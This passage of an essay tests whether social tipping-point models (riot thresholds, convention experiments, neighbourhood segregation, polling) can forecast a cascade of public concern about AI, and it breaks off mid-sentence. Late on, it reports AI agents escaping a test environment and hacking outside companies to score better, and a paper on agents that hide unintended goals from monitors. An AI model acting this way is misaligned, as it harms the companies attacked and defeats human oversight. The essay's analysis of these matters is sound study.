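The last five rows are more troubling for a forecaster. All 30 of these societies had the baseline tipping point of 43%, at which the original model predicts no change, yet 16 of them changed. Andreoni and colleagues can account for this by saying that the poll and the other measures raised γ, in the poll's case by 345%. But they inferred these increases from what the societies did, so the increases explain the results without having predicted them. (For the two rows on information and polls, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, give a total of ten societies that changed instead of nine.)

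The poll's effect does support Kuran's emphasis on expectations. The poll didn't change anyone's payoffs, and by the time it took place participants could already work out that most people would prefer green. Seeing the majority confirmed still seems to have persuaded people that others were about to move.

Rewarding early movers was less effective. The researchers promised a bonus to the four people who had chosen the winning colour for longest. Groups of instigators formed in all six societies, but only three societies changed. The bonus did not encourage people with slightly higher thresholds to switch, and without them an instigator is isolated, like the lone window-breaker in Granovetter's square. Faster feedback led fewer people to try green, perhaps because they found out sooner that hardly anyone was following.

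When participants could choose how heavily to penalise one another, they raised the penalty over time, even as more of them came to prefer green, apparently to avoid the costs of a messy transition. People outside the laboratory also choose how harshly to treat dissenters, so a forecaster would have to predict both the penalty and how people respond to it.

### Where the 25% comes from

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players paired up at random and each typed a name for a face they could both see. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name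 and kept to it.

The confederates failed to spread the new name in all five groups where they made up 21% or less of the players. At the end, an average of only 6% of the other players in these groups were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31% of the players, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the confederates succeeded in the group with more of them and failed in the other.

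The researchers had predicted a tipping point of about 25% from a simple model in which each player remembers the last 12 names that partners used and chooses the most common one. The figure of 12 came from earlier games on the same website, and the rule correctly predicts about 80% of players' choices.

Suppose 20% of a large group are confederates who always use the new name, and everyone else uses the old one. By chance, a few players will have met so many confederates lately that the new name looks more common to them. If players settle ties at random, about 1.2% of them will switch, compared with about 3.4% if confederates make up 25% of the group. Each player who switches then exposes others to the new name. With 20% confederates, this feedback soon fades and the new name settles at about 21% of all choices, but with 25% it keeps growing until everyone has switched. The low resting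 point disappears when confederates reach about 24.2% of the group, in the same way that one disappears in Granovetter's riot model. The researchers' simulations gave the same threshold.

The critical share therefore depends on the details of the game. In their paper's supplement, Centola and colleagues show that it is just over 10% if players remember four rounds, but 40% if they remember 100, because a long memory contains fewer misleading runs. If matching on the new name pays twice as much as matching on the old one, the critical share falls below 10%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) also gets 10% with a different assumption about how players choose. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites proposed values of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate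 leadership and as little as 0.3% for some changes in language.

Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. The figure is the share of confederates needed, who used the new name in every round whatever happened, rather than the share of people who must favour a change. A survey that finds 25% support for a new norm will include many people who would give up after a few awkward conversations. The experiment does show that researchers can measure how people respond to one another in one set of games and use this to predict roughly where a new set will tip. Andreoni and colleagues add that their model correctly predicts the outcome in all ten groups.

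### A payoff nobody wrote down

Both experiments used choices that meant nothing to the participants outside the game. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with choices that did mean something to participants outside the game, run in the weeks around the 2020 American presidential election. The analysis covered 805 people in 68 groups, each all Democrats or all Republicans. Players earned 200 points if they made the same choice as a random partner and 50 if they didn't.

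Once a group had settled on one of two options, the researchers changed the payoffs for about half its members, who would now earn 350 points for choosing the other option, whatever their partner did. The rest kept their old payoffs, so they could expect to earn more by switching once more than half of their possible partners had switched.

Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and the others chose between pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The pictures didn't affect anyone's earnings, so a model based on money alone would predict the same outcome with either set of labels.

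With the symbols, most groups tipped. By the final round, about 94% of the players with the new incentive had switched, and so had 76% of those without it. With the pictures, the figures were 66% and 22%. A third of the players with the incentive gave up at least 150 points a round rather than choose the other side's candidate. That was enough to block the cascade, because only half the group had the incentive. When two-thirds of that half switched, only a third of the group had moved, and the players without the incentive still did better by staying put.

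The researchers summarise this with a measure of spillover, which is 0 if the new choice ends up as common as the incentive and 1 if everybody adopts it. It averaged 0.69 with the symbols and −0.13 with the pictures, and the second figure wasn't significantly different from zero. The groups with pictures remained divided rather than keeping the old norm, so partners repeatedly failed to match and lost money.

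A forecaster who knew every payoff in the game exactly would still have predicted the wrong result. This doesn't refute threshold models, because party loyalty could have raised these players' thresholds, as any other deterrent to switching would. But on an issue that people associate with a political party, the rewards and penalties an observer can see may be a poor guide to thresholds. Surveys could help to measure the effect of loyalty, since Ehret and colleagues found that people who felt more strongly about the two parties were less likely to switch when the labels were political.

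### When white residents leave a neighbourhood

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate tipping points from behaviour. The largest test is of Schelling's model of segregation. In this model, white residents tolerate some minority neighbours, but once the minority share passes a tipping point, some white residents leave, which prompts others to leave until no white residents remain.

Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in American census data from 1970 to 2000. Their sample grew to about 40,000 tracts, which are areas of roughly 4,000 people, in 114 metropolitan areas. For each city and decade, they used a random two-thirds of the tracts to find the minority share at which white population growth fell from above the city's average to below it. They used only the remaining third to measure the size of the drop.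 This matters because a search for the steepest fall in noisy data will find one even if there is no tipping point.

Growth in the white population was lower just beyond the estimated tipping points, by 12 percentage points of the tract's initial population in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. Poverty, unemployment and the type of housing didn't explain the drops. Rents showed no sudden change at the tipping point, and cities where white residents held more tolerant racial attitudes had higher tipping points, both of which also fit the theory. Not every city fitted the pattern. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, for instance, growth changed smoothly.

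Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used census tracts from the same three decades and concluded that Schelling's model "largely fails the tests". White flight was greater from neighbourhoods that began with a high share of white residents than from more mixed ones, whereas the model implies that mixed neighbourhoods are the unstable ones.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Card and colleagues counted white residents, but they describe an earlier version of Easterly's study as being about racial shares. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a tract with 950 white and 50 minority residents gains 50 white and 150 minority residents, its white population grows but its white share falls from 95% to 83%. The studies also tested different versions of the theory. Card and colleagues tested a version in which mixed neighbourhoods can be stable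 below the tipping point and tip only beyond it. A follow-up by Card and his co-authors found that neighbourhoods below the tipping point attracted both white and minority residents, which supports this version. Easterly's result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that every mixed neighbourhood is unstable, but weaker evidence against tipping itself.

Neither study forecast anything. Card and colleagues located each tipping point using what had happened in other tracts of the same city in the same decade, which a forecaster wouldn't yet know. A forecaster would naturally use the previous decade's tipping point instead, but the correlation between cities' estimates for the 1970s and 1980s was only 0.46. The 1980s tipping points averaged 13.5%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points across cities. Knowing a city's earlier tipping point would have reduced the typical error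 only from 10 points to 9. Estimation error probably explains some of this instability, since the correlation between the 1980s and 1990s was 0.59, but a forecaster would have had to use the estimates available.

### How a little randomness can help

The models have an undeserved reputation for implying that crowds are unpredictable even in principle. That reputation rests largely on Granovetter's examples of how removing one person can stop a riot, which assume that everyone applies their threshold exactly.

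Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption. If T is a person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both as percentages, the chance that the person takes part at each step is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))).

Someone with a threshold of 30% has a 2% chance of rioting when a tenth of the crowd is rioting, a 27% chance when a quarter is, and a 50% chance when the riot reaches their threshold. People can also drop out after joining. Averaged over all situations, a person acts against their threshold about 3% of the time.

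The researchers simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, drawing each person's threshold from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread of 12.2 points. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot stalled in the rest. When the randomness was added, everyone in every crowd was rioting within 25 steps.

When thresholds are exact, a riot stops for good at the first gap in their distribution. With some randomness, someone just beyond the gap will soon join anyway and close it. This happens faster in bigger groups, because more people are near their thresholds at any moment. In crowds of 1,000, everyone had joined within ten steps, but in groups of ten the outcome remained almost as unpredictable as with exact thresholds.

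This is a serious objection to the claim that a large crowd's behaviour must depend on one or two individuals. If people waver even slightly, a forecaster doesn't need to know whether somebody in the square has a threshold of exactly 1%. But people in the simulation reconsider at every step, so an unlikely decision gets many chances to happen. A crowd with only one evening to start a riot may not have enough of those chances. Macy and Evtushenko also chose the amount of randomness rather than measuring it.

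Randomness shifts the boundary between calm and riot but doesn't remove it. In a very large crowd, this much randomness has nearly the same effect as more variation in thresholds. It raises the effective spread from 12.2 points to about 15, which is well past the critical value. But a crowd with a spread of about 8.4 points, which would stay calm if everyone followed their threshold exactly, is now at the boundary. The simulations contain a second unpredictable region of this kind, where crowds that would otherwise certainly have failed to riot sometimes do so because someone acts before their threshold is reached. Randomness therefore makes some outcomes easier to forecast and others harder, so a forecaster has to know how much of it there is.

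### How precise a forecaster would have to be

Suppose a forecaster knows that a population's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, and only has to estimate the spread. The model predicts a small riot if the spread is 12 percentage points, but one that includes everyone if it is just above 12.2. Near this boundary, an estimate should be accurate to within about 0.2 points to be useful.

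If n people report their thresholds without error, the standard error of the estimated spread s is

s/√(2n).

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth. Setting 2 × 12.2/√(2n) equal to 0.2 gives an n of about 7,400. That is a large survey, but a government or a big polling company could easily afford it.

Even a perfect survey of the population wouldn't be enough to predict what a small crowd will do. If 100 people gather at random, the spread of their thresholds will typically differ from the population's by about 12.2/√200, or 0.9 points. Most such crowds will have a spread between 10.5 and 13.9, which could fall on either side of the boundary, so the forecaster would have to survey the crowd itself. In a population of ten million, this random variation is only about 0.003 points, too small to prevent a forecast of a nationwide shift.

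The harder problem is measuring thresholds without error, because random mistakes in people's answers make thresholds look more varied than they are. If the true spread is 11 points and answers are typically off by 6, the measured spread will be √(11² + 6²), or about 12.5. A crowd that would stay calm then looks like one that will riot, and asking more people only makes the forecaster more confident in the wrong answer. Even rounding increases the measured spread. If everybody gives their threshold to the nearest ten percentage points, a spread of 12.2 will look like 12.5.

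A forecaster who knew the size of these errors could correct for them, but only if they were errors in reporting. A person who says 20% one day and 30% the next may have misjudged a fixed threshold, or may actually be willing to join at different points on different days. In the second case the variation would be real, and Macy and Evtushenko found that this kind of randomness can set off a cascade. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly and also observe what they do.

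The bell curve is also a large assumption. Most of the 7,400 respondents have thresholds in the middle of the distribution, and their answers help to estimate the number of possible instigators only because the curve's shape lets the forecaster infer the tail from the middle. Without that assumption, the forecaster has to count the people with the lowest thresholds directly. At a spread of 12.2, about 2.02% of people would riot unprompted, and at 12.4 about 2.19% would. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 28,000 error-free answers, and the forecaster would still need to know how many people have thresholds of 1%, 2% and so on.

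These requirements apply only near the boundary. If the spread is 6 points, a survey of 100 people would put it between about 5 and 7, and moderate errors in the answers wouldn't change the forecast. So a modest survey can sometimes show that a population is far from tipping, if its thresholds roughly follow a bell curve and don't change. A sudden, surprising shift is more likely to come from a population near the boundary, where the same survey couldn't show whether the population will tip.

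The laboratory results are most useful for judging what makes a shift more likely. Smaller penalties for nonconformity, larger benefits from change, and polls that reveal a majority all helped societies abandon an old norm, and there is clear reason to expect each to have a similar effect elsewhere. The tipping points of 25% and 35% don't transfer, because the researchers calculated them from payoffs, memories and beliefs specific to their games. Even a forecaster who knew those inputs perfectly would sometimes be unable to predict the outcome. Andreoni and colleagues ran each condition six times, and in two conditions exactly three societies changed. Anyone who knew only the rules could have done no better than give each society in those two conditions an even chance, and a country facing a possible upheaval goes through it only once.

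## How much weight the models can bear in forecasts about AI

The argument for expecting a preference cascade about AI is that many people are privately worried but keep quiet because they are waiting for others to speak, so a modest trigger could make expressed concern jump. The two best-known essays on the question accept much of this argument, but neither predicts the jump.

### The smoke-filled room

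In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported an experiment where students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, uses it to explain why people don't act on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. He says that students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. If each of those students had been as likely to respond as a student alone, somebody would have responded in about 98% of groups.

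Yudkowsky blames pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while watching the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks no such alarm will sound for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of danger until AGI arrives. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned more about how easy chess was to automate than about the progress of AI.

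Yudkowsky therefore supplies the first two parts of the argument but rejects the third. He expects people not to act on the warning signs until very near the end.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that shame about looking frightened makes people less cautious, but doubts that it paralyses them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, or because someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew without an alarm, as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking early.

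Those few people are instigators in Granovetter's sense, but Grace expects a slow ratchet rather than a sudden jump. A threshold model can produce either. If thresholds are thinly spread, each new speaker brings in a few more over several years. A jump requires many people whose thresholds are just above the number now speaking, and neither essay gives a reason to think there are many such people.

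Grace also suggests that a respected person's statement works more like an alarm than a technical advance does, because someone else has taken responsibility for judging the danger. Something close to this happened on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him in effect accusing many executives and senior researchers of preference falsification. He says they choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

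Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade as one explanation of why Coxon's post spread so far. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Their minds change, so a forecaster can expect this kind of cascade without assuming that anyone is hiding their views today.

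Other recent writers doubt that warnings of extinction will move many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that such warnings won't build a mass movement, and pollsters at the magazine The Argument think most voters who expect the worst don't give it much priority.

### What the public says and how much it matters to them

Americans readily tell pollsters that AI worries them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wording, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In spring 2026, 75% of the people YouGov (2026) surveyed wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) reviewed 28 surveys from that year and found that concern was already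 high.

Concern about AI could still be hidden despite these polls, because they may be measuring private opinion. An anonymous online survey is closer to a secret ballot than to a conversation at work. The men in the Saudi experiment told surveyors that they supported women working, but rarely told each other. Americans could likewise tell YouGov that they are worried about AI and keep quiet in front of their colleagues.

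That reply explains why people stay silent, but not why they rank AI so low when answering in private. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, roughly 2% did both. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Thinking extinction likely seems to have made almost no difference to how much people cared about AI as a political issue.

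These people don't rank AI high even in an anonymous survey, so hidden preference is a poor explanation for their inaction. If fear of ridicule were holding them back, we would expect them to rank it high in the survey and say nothing in public.

Some of the belief also seems weakly held. In a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults conducted by YouGov in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). At least 24% must therefore have said both that AI was likely to become too advanced to control and that it was likely never to surpass human intelligence. Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, but people who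 give both probably haven't thought much about either. A forecaster shouldn't treat them as committed opponents waiting for a signal.

British evidence supports the same conclusion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered test in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay adds that about 300 people came to the largest protest held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching through London, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But a nearby data centre also gives people something specific to stop.

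It would still be useful to know whether people underestimate how worried others are about AI. Polls about AI usually ask people for their own opinions, not for a guess about everyone else's. People who follow the news have had many chances to learn that most Americans are uneasy, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but they could have heard about it without learning what their neighbours think. Polls could check this by adding one question, as the Saudi researchers did.

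### Researchers, laboratory staff and legislators

AI researchers openly disagree with the public. KIRO 7 reports that experts are far more optimistic than other Americans about what AI will do for the economy, health care and education. The experts also disagree among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. A forecaster can't count the optimists among people with hidden fears just because they work in the field.

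That doesn't rule out social pressure. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which famous researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI couldn't achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concludes that the earlier confidence was partly a performance for the audience. The panellists may instead have found the second question harder, since someone can be sure that AGI is far off without knowing what AI will achieve in the next two years.

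An anonymous survey could show whether researchers say something different in private, but only if it asked the same question they had answered in public. Wording can change the answers a lot. In a 2017 survey that Yudkowsky cites, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to automate all occupations within 121 years, but an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44. Answers from a panel discussion and a survey could easily differ by that much without anyone hiding a view.

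Preference falsification is most plausible among the staff of AI companies, who have salaries and shares to lose. Coxon resigned weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

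Somebody who had already left spoke first and current staff followed, which looks like the start of a cascade, but much of what they said was already public. Axios points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken the year before of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Employees can't have risked much by agreeing with their chief executive. They may have been holding back blunt statements about their own company, such as Hubinger's admission, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

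Six weeks earlier, staff at several companies had published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signature count is a small test of whether people signing led others to sign.

| Date in 2026 | Signatures | New signatures per day since the last count |
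|---|---|---|
| 28 July (launch) | 1,134 | – |
| 30 July | 1,273 | about 70 |
| 2 August | 1,324 | about 17 |

The launch figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the later figures come from Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) and Willison (2026). In a cascade, each group of signers would have brought in a larger one, at least for a while. Signing instead slowed within days, even though anyone waiting for a thousand colleagues or a chief executive to sign could now see both on the list.

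Before the launch, the letter went from no signatures to 1,134. That could have been a cascade, or the organisers could have emailed a thousand people who were happy to sign at once. To tell which, we would need to know when each person was asked, when they signed and how many names they had seen by then. Even then, we would only have a range for most people's thresholds.

Signatures are an uncertain guide to private opinion. Someone who wants AI development stopped immediately could sign this mild letter and still hide most of what they think. Someone who isn't worried could also sign because Amodei did, which would be preference falsification in the other direction.

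Some staff do think they know too little about one another's views. In another open letter, Google and OpenAI employees who wanted limits on military AI accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. The tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They said the letter was meant to create a shared understanding, which is very close to the common knowledge in Chwe's model. An anonymous survey of staff at the large companies would show whether there was hidden agreement for such letters to reveal.

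Legislators are different again, because they act in public and can see who has joined a campaign. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to talk about current problems instead. If politicians thought concern about extinction was ridiculous, ControlAI should have won much less support.

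The effect of the briefings is harder to identify. Alfour describes his method as getting people's attention and then informing them, which suggests that lawmakers learned something new. But some may already have been worried and wanted others to join them. ControlAI could find out by asking lawmakers for their views in confidence before each briefing, and then telling a random half of them how many colleagues had signed up. If the number made no difference, the lawmakers hadn't been waiting for more colleagues to sign up.

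American politicians also track what voters think. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had welcomed data centres, but both moved to pause or restrict them in the summer of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that surveys by then had found more than 70% of people opposed having a data centre nearby. A politician who changes position after seeing such figures may not have been hiding a strong view.

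### Three events as rough tests

In a preference cascade, people would talk about AI much more, while anonymous polls would show about as much worry as before. If worry also rose in the anonymous polls, that would suggest people had changed their minds.

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, and whether they expect its effects on society to be negative. Our World in Data points out that such long-run figures are rare for AI.

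| When YouGov asked | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| Late 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| Spring 2026 | – | 46% |

At the end of May 2023, Hinton, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was the closest the field had come to a fire alarm, since many of the most respected people in AI publicly agreed that the danger deserved attention. In the month before the statement, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 were. MarketingProfs reported that the figure was 36% by late 2024.

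So the statement didn't produce a lasting rise in private concern. It could still have made people more willing to voice concern they already had, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that the statement increased public interest in regulating AI. A brief surge in June 2023 might have faded before November. But a forecast of a preference cascade implies a more lasting change, because people don't quickly forget that others agree with them.

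In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 47% of people expected negative effects from AI, up 13 points in about six months. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The following spring, the share expecting negative effects was 46%.

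The institute's supporters could hardly have revealed much hidden caution to pollsters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found in a survey from the same month that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards, and that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

The third test is messier because several things happened within seven weeks. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The staff letter followed a week later, and Coxon resigned in September.

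Polls from that autumn show a great deal of concern about AI. In September, respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can create the false appearance of a cascade. The Argument's 27% in early June is the share of registered voters who thought extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac's 73% in September is the share of people who were concerned about a threat. The difference between them isn't evidence of a jump, because people can worry about a threat without expecting it to happen. Comparing Yahoo's 53% in October 2025 with The Argument's 27% would suggest that belief in extinction had halved, which is just as implausible.

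The best comparison uses YouGov's own question. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the figures were 61% and 44% by about September 2026. In a separate poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

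These are private answers, so the rise among liberals mostly means that liberals changed their minds. They had little apparent reason to hide their fears from YouGov in 2023, when slightly more conservatives reported the same fears. The split also matters for any future cascade. If people look mainly to their own party, there may be two separate totals to watch, and a surge on one side could make the other side less willing to join, much as party loyalty blocked tipping in the Biden and Trump experiment.

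We can't attribute the rise to the events of that summer either, because three years separate the two polls. Other worries about AI were already growing before OpenAI's disclosure. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

Coxon's post is a better case for the models because it resembled earlier posts that had less effect. It drew over 110 million views on X. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. In Watts's simulations, too, a rare large cascade began with someone no different from those who started cascades that failed.

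But the circumstances had also changed. Leike wrote before most people had heard of a dispute over data centres, while Coxon wrote weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Coxon also had the backing of a senior researcher who still worked at Anthropic. Lichtenberg concludes that the timing was right, which could mean that people's thresholds had fallen, that the news had persuaded them, or both. The view count also includes everyone who saw the post and thought it was nonsense. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder or marketing, so even this warning sign was open to dispute, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

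Some people gave their reasons for speaking out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said companies might have to pace the development of AI. If we take him at his word, he was responding to the incident itself, not to the number of people who had already spoken.

Information alone can move opinions about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%, and those who already knew the subject well shifted least. That is what we would expect if people were learning. If the event had only made people feel safe admitting fears they already held, the well-informed should have shifted at least as much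 as everyone else. The attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, so we can infer little from the size of the shift about how the country as a whole would respond.

None of the three events gives clear evidence of a preference cascade among the public. The first two did not change private opinion or, as far as anyone has measured, public behaviour. The third coincided with a change in private opinion, which suggests that people were responding to news and persuasion.

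### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that expressed concern about AI will jump in the coming year. She then learns that many people are hiding their concern. How much should she change her estimate?

It depends on how often hidden concern turns up when nothing follows. Suppose it precedes 80% of jumps, but is also present in 60% of years without one. Out of 1,000 such years, 50 would have a jump, and 40 of those would have had hidden concern beforehand. Of the 950 quiet years, 570 would have had it too. So the chance of a jump, given hidden concern, is

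40 ÷ (40 + 570) = 6.6%.

Her forecast has risen by less than two percentage points. If she had learned instead that there was almost no hidden concern, the same reasoning would give 10 ÷ (10 + 380), or 2.6%. The forecast stays above zero because a shocking event can make people speak up whether or not they were hiding anything.

On these numbers, even a perfect measurement of hidden concern would leave her forecast between 2.6% and 6.6%. For the general public, the evidence so far points towards the lower figure, since people tell pollsters that they are worried and also that they have other priorities. For laboratory staff, it might point towards the higher figure if a confidential survey confirmed what Coxon says he heard.

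The 80% and 60% are invented, and it would be hard to replace them with real figures. Imagine that researchers followed 20 controversial issues for ten years, measured hidden concern every year, and saw ten jumps in 200 issue-years, a base rate of 5%. If hidden concern had preceded eight of the ten jumps, the true share of jumps it precedes could plausibly be anything from about 44% to 97%. If hidden concern was also present in 60% of the quiet years, the forecast chance of a jump after finding it would be between 3.7% and 7.9%. Because that range includes the base rate, the researchers still couldn't say whether hidden concern made a jump more or less likely.

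The sign's usefulness depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, in the example. A more useful sign would be much more common before jumps than in quiet years.

| How many times as common the sign is before a jump | A 5% forecast becomes |
|---|---|
| 1.33 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |

### Measurements that would raise the ratio

Hidden concern has a low ratio because it is only one of several things a preference cascade needs. In many years people hide their worries and no cascade follows, because they already know that others agree, or because they would need to see far more people speak out than they are likely to see. Measuring these other conditions would remove some false alarms.

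A cheap first test would be to ask people how many others they think are worried about AI. If they guess correctly, news about what others think can't set off a cascade. A better test is to tell a random half of them the true figure and see whether they speak up more than the rest. That would measure the response directly. It would also detect the opposite effect, found in Hong Kong, where students who learned that a march was popular became less likely to go.

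Suppose that, among years with hidden concern, three in four of those that lead to a jump also pass both of these tests, but only one in five of the quiet years do. The combined sign would then precede 60% of jumps and appear in 12% of quiet years. It would be five times as common before a jump as in a quiet year, so seeing it would raise the forecast from 5% to about 21%.

But a forecaster can multiply the ratios of several measures only if the measures are independent. Three independent measures with a ratio of 1.33 each would raise the 5% to 11%. If all three measure the same thing, such as a general reluctance to discuss politics at work, the forecast should stay at 6.6%.

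Thresholds are the most valuable thing to measure and the hardest to measure for a whole country, where an error of a fraction of a point can matter near the boundary. Measuring them inside a company is more practical. The organisers of an open letter could let staff pledge in confidence to sign once a certain number of colleagues had pledged, with each person choosing their own number. The pledges would be binding, so staff would have a reason to answer carefully. Before publishing any names, the organisers could use Granovetter's rule to work out how many signatures they would get. They would learn nothing about staff who didn't trust them enough to pledge, and those staff may be the ones who hide their views most.

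Researchers may be able to test these models even better when the crowd consists of AI agents. *Would we see it coming* applies Granovetter's and Kuran's models to agents that conceal goals their developers didn't intend. Each agent reveals its goals once enough others have revealed theirs. In the paper's simulations, someone monitoring the agents' overall behaviour can detect the cascade only while it is spreading, and gets less warning when the agents are more alike. The paper presents these results as illustrations, not as evidence about real agents. But developers can test a real agent by running it many times from the same starting point and varying only how many of its peers appear to have misbehaved. This applies the strategy method to real choices instead of hypothetical ones, although it would fail if the agent recognised the test.

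### Deciding in advance what would count

Anyone who forecasts a preference cascade about AI should say beforehand what would count as one, because otherwise almost any busy month of news will seem to qualify.

Researchers could ask the same 2,000 people every month, in confidence, how worried they were about AI, whether they had voiced such a worry to anyone outside their household in the past month, and how many others they thought were worried. Choosing early what counts as a jump matters more than the exact numbers used. For example, a jump could be a rise of at least ten percentage points within three months in the share who had voiced a worry, with at least half of the rise lasting another three months.

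To call the jump a preference cascade, the researchers would also need to find that:

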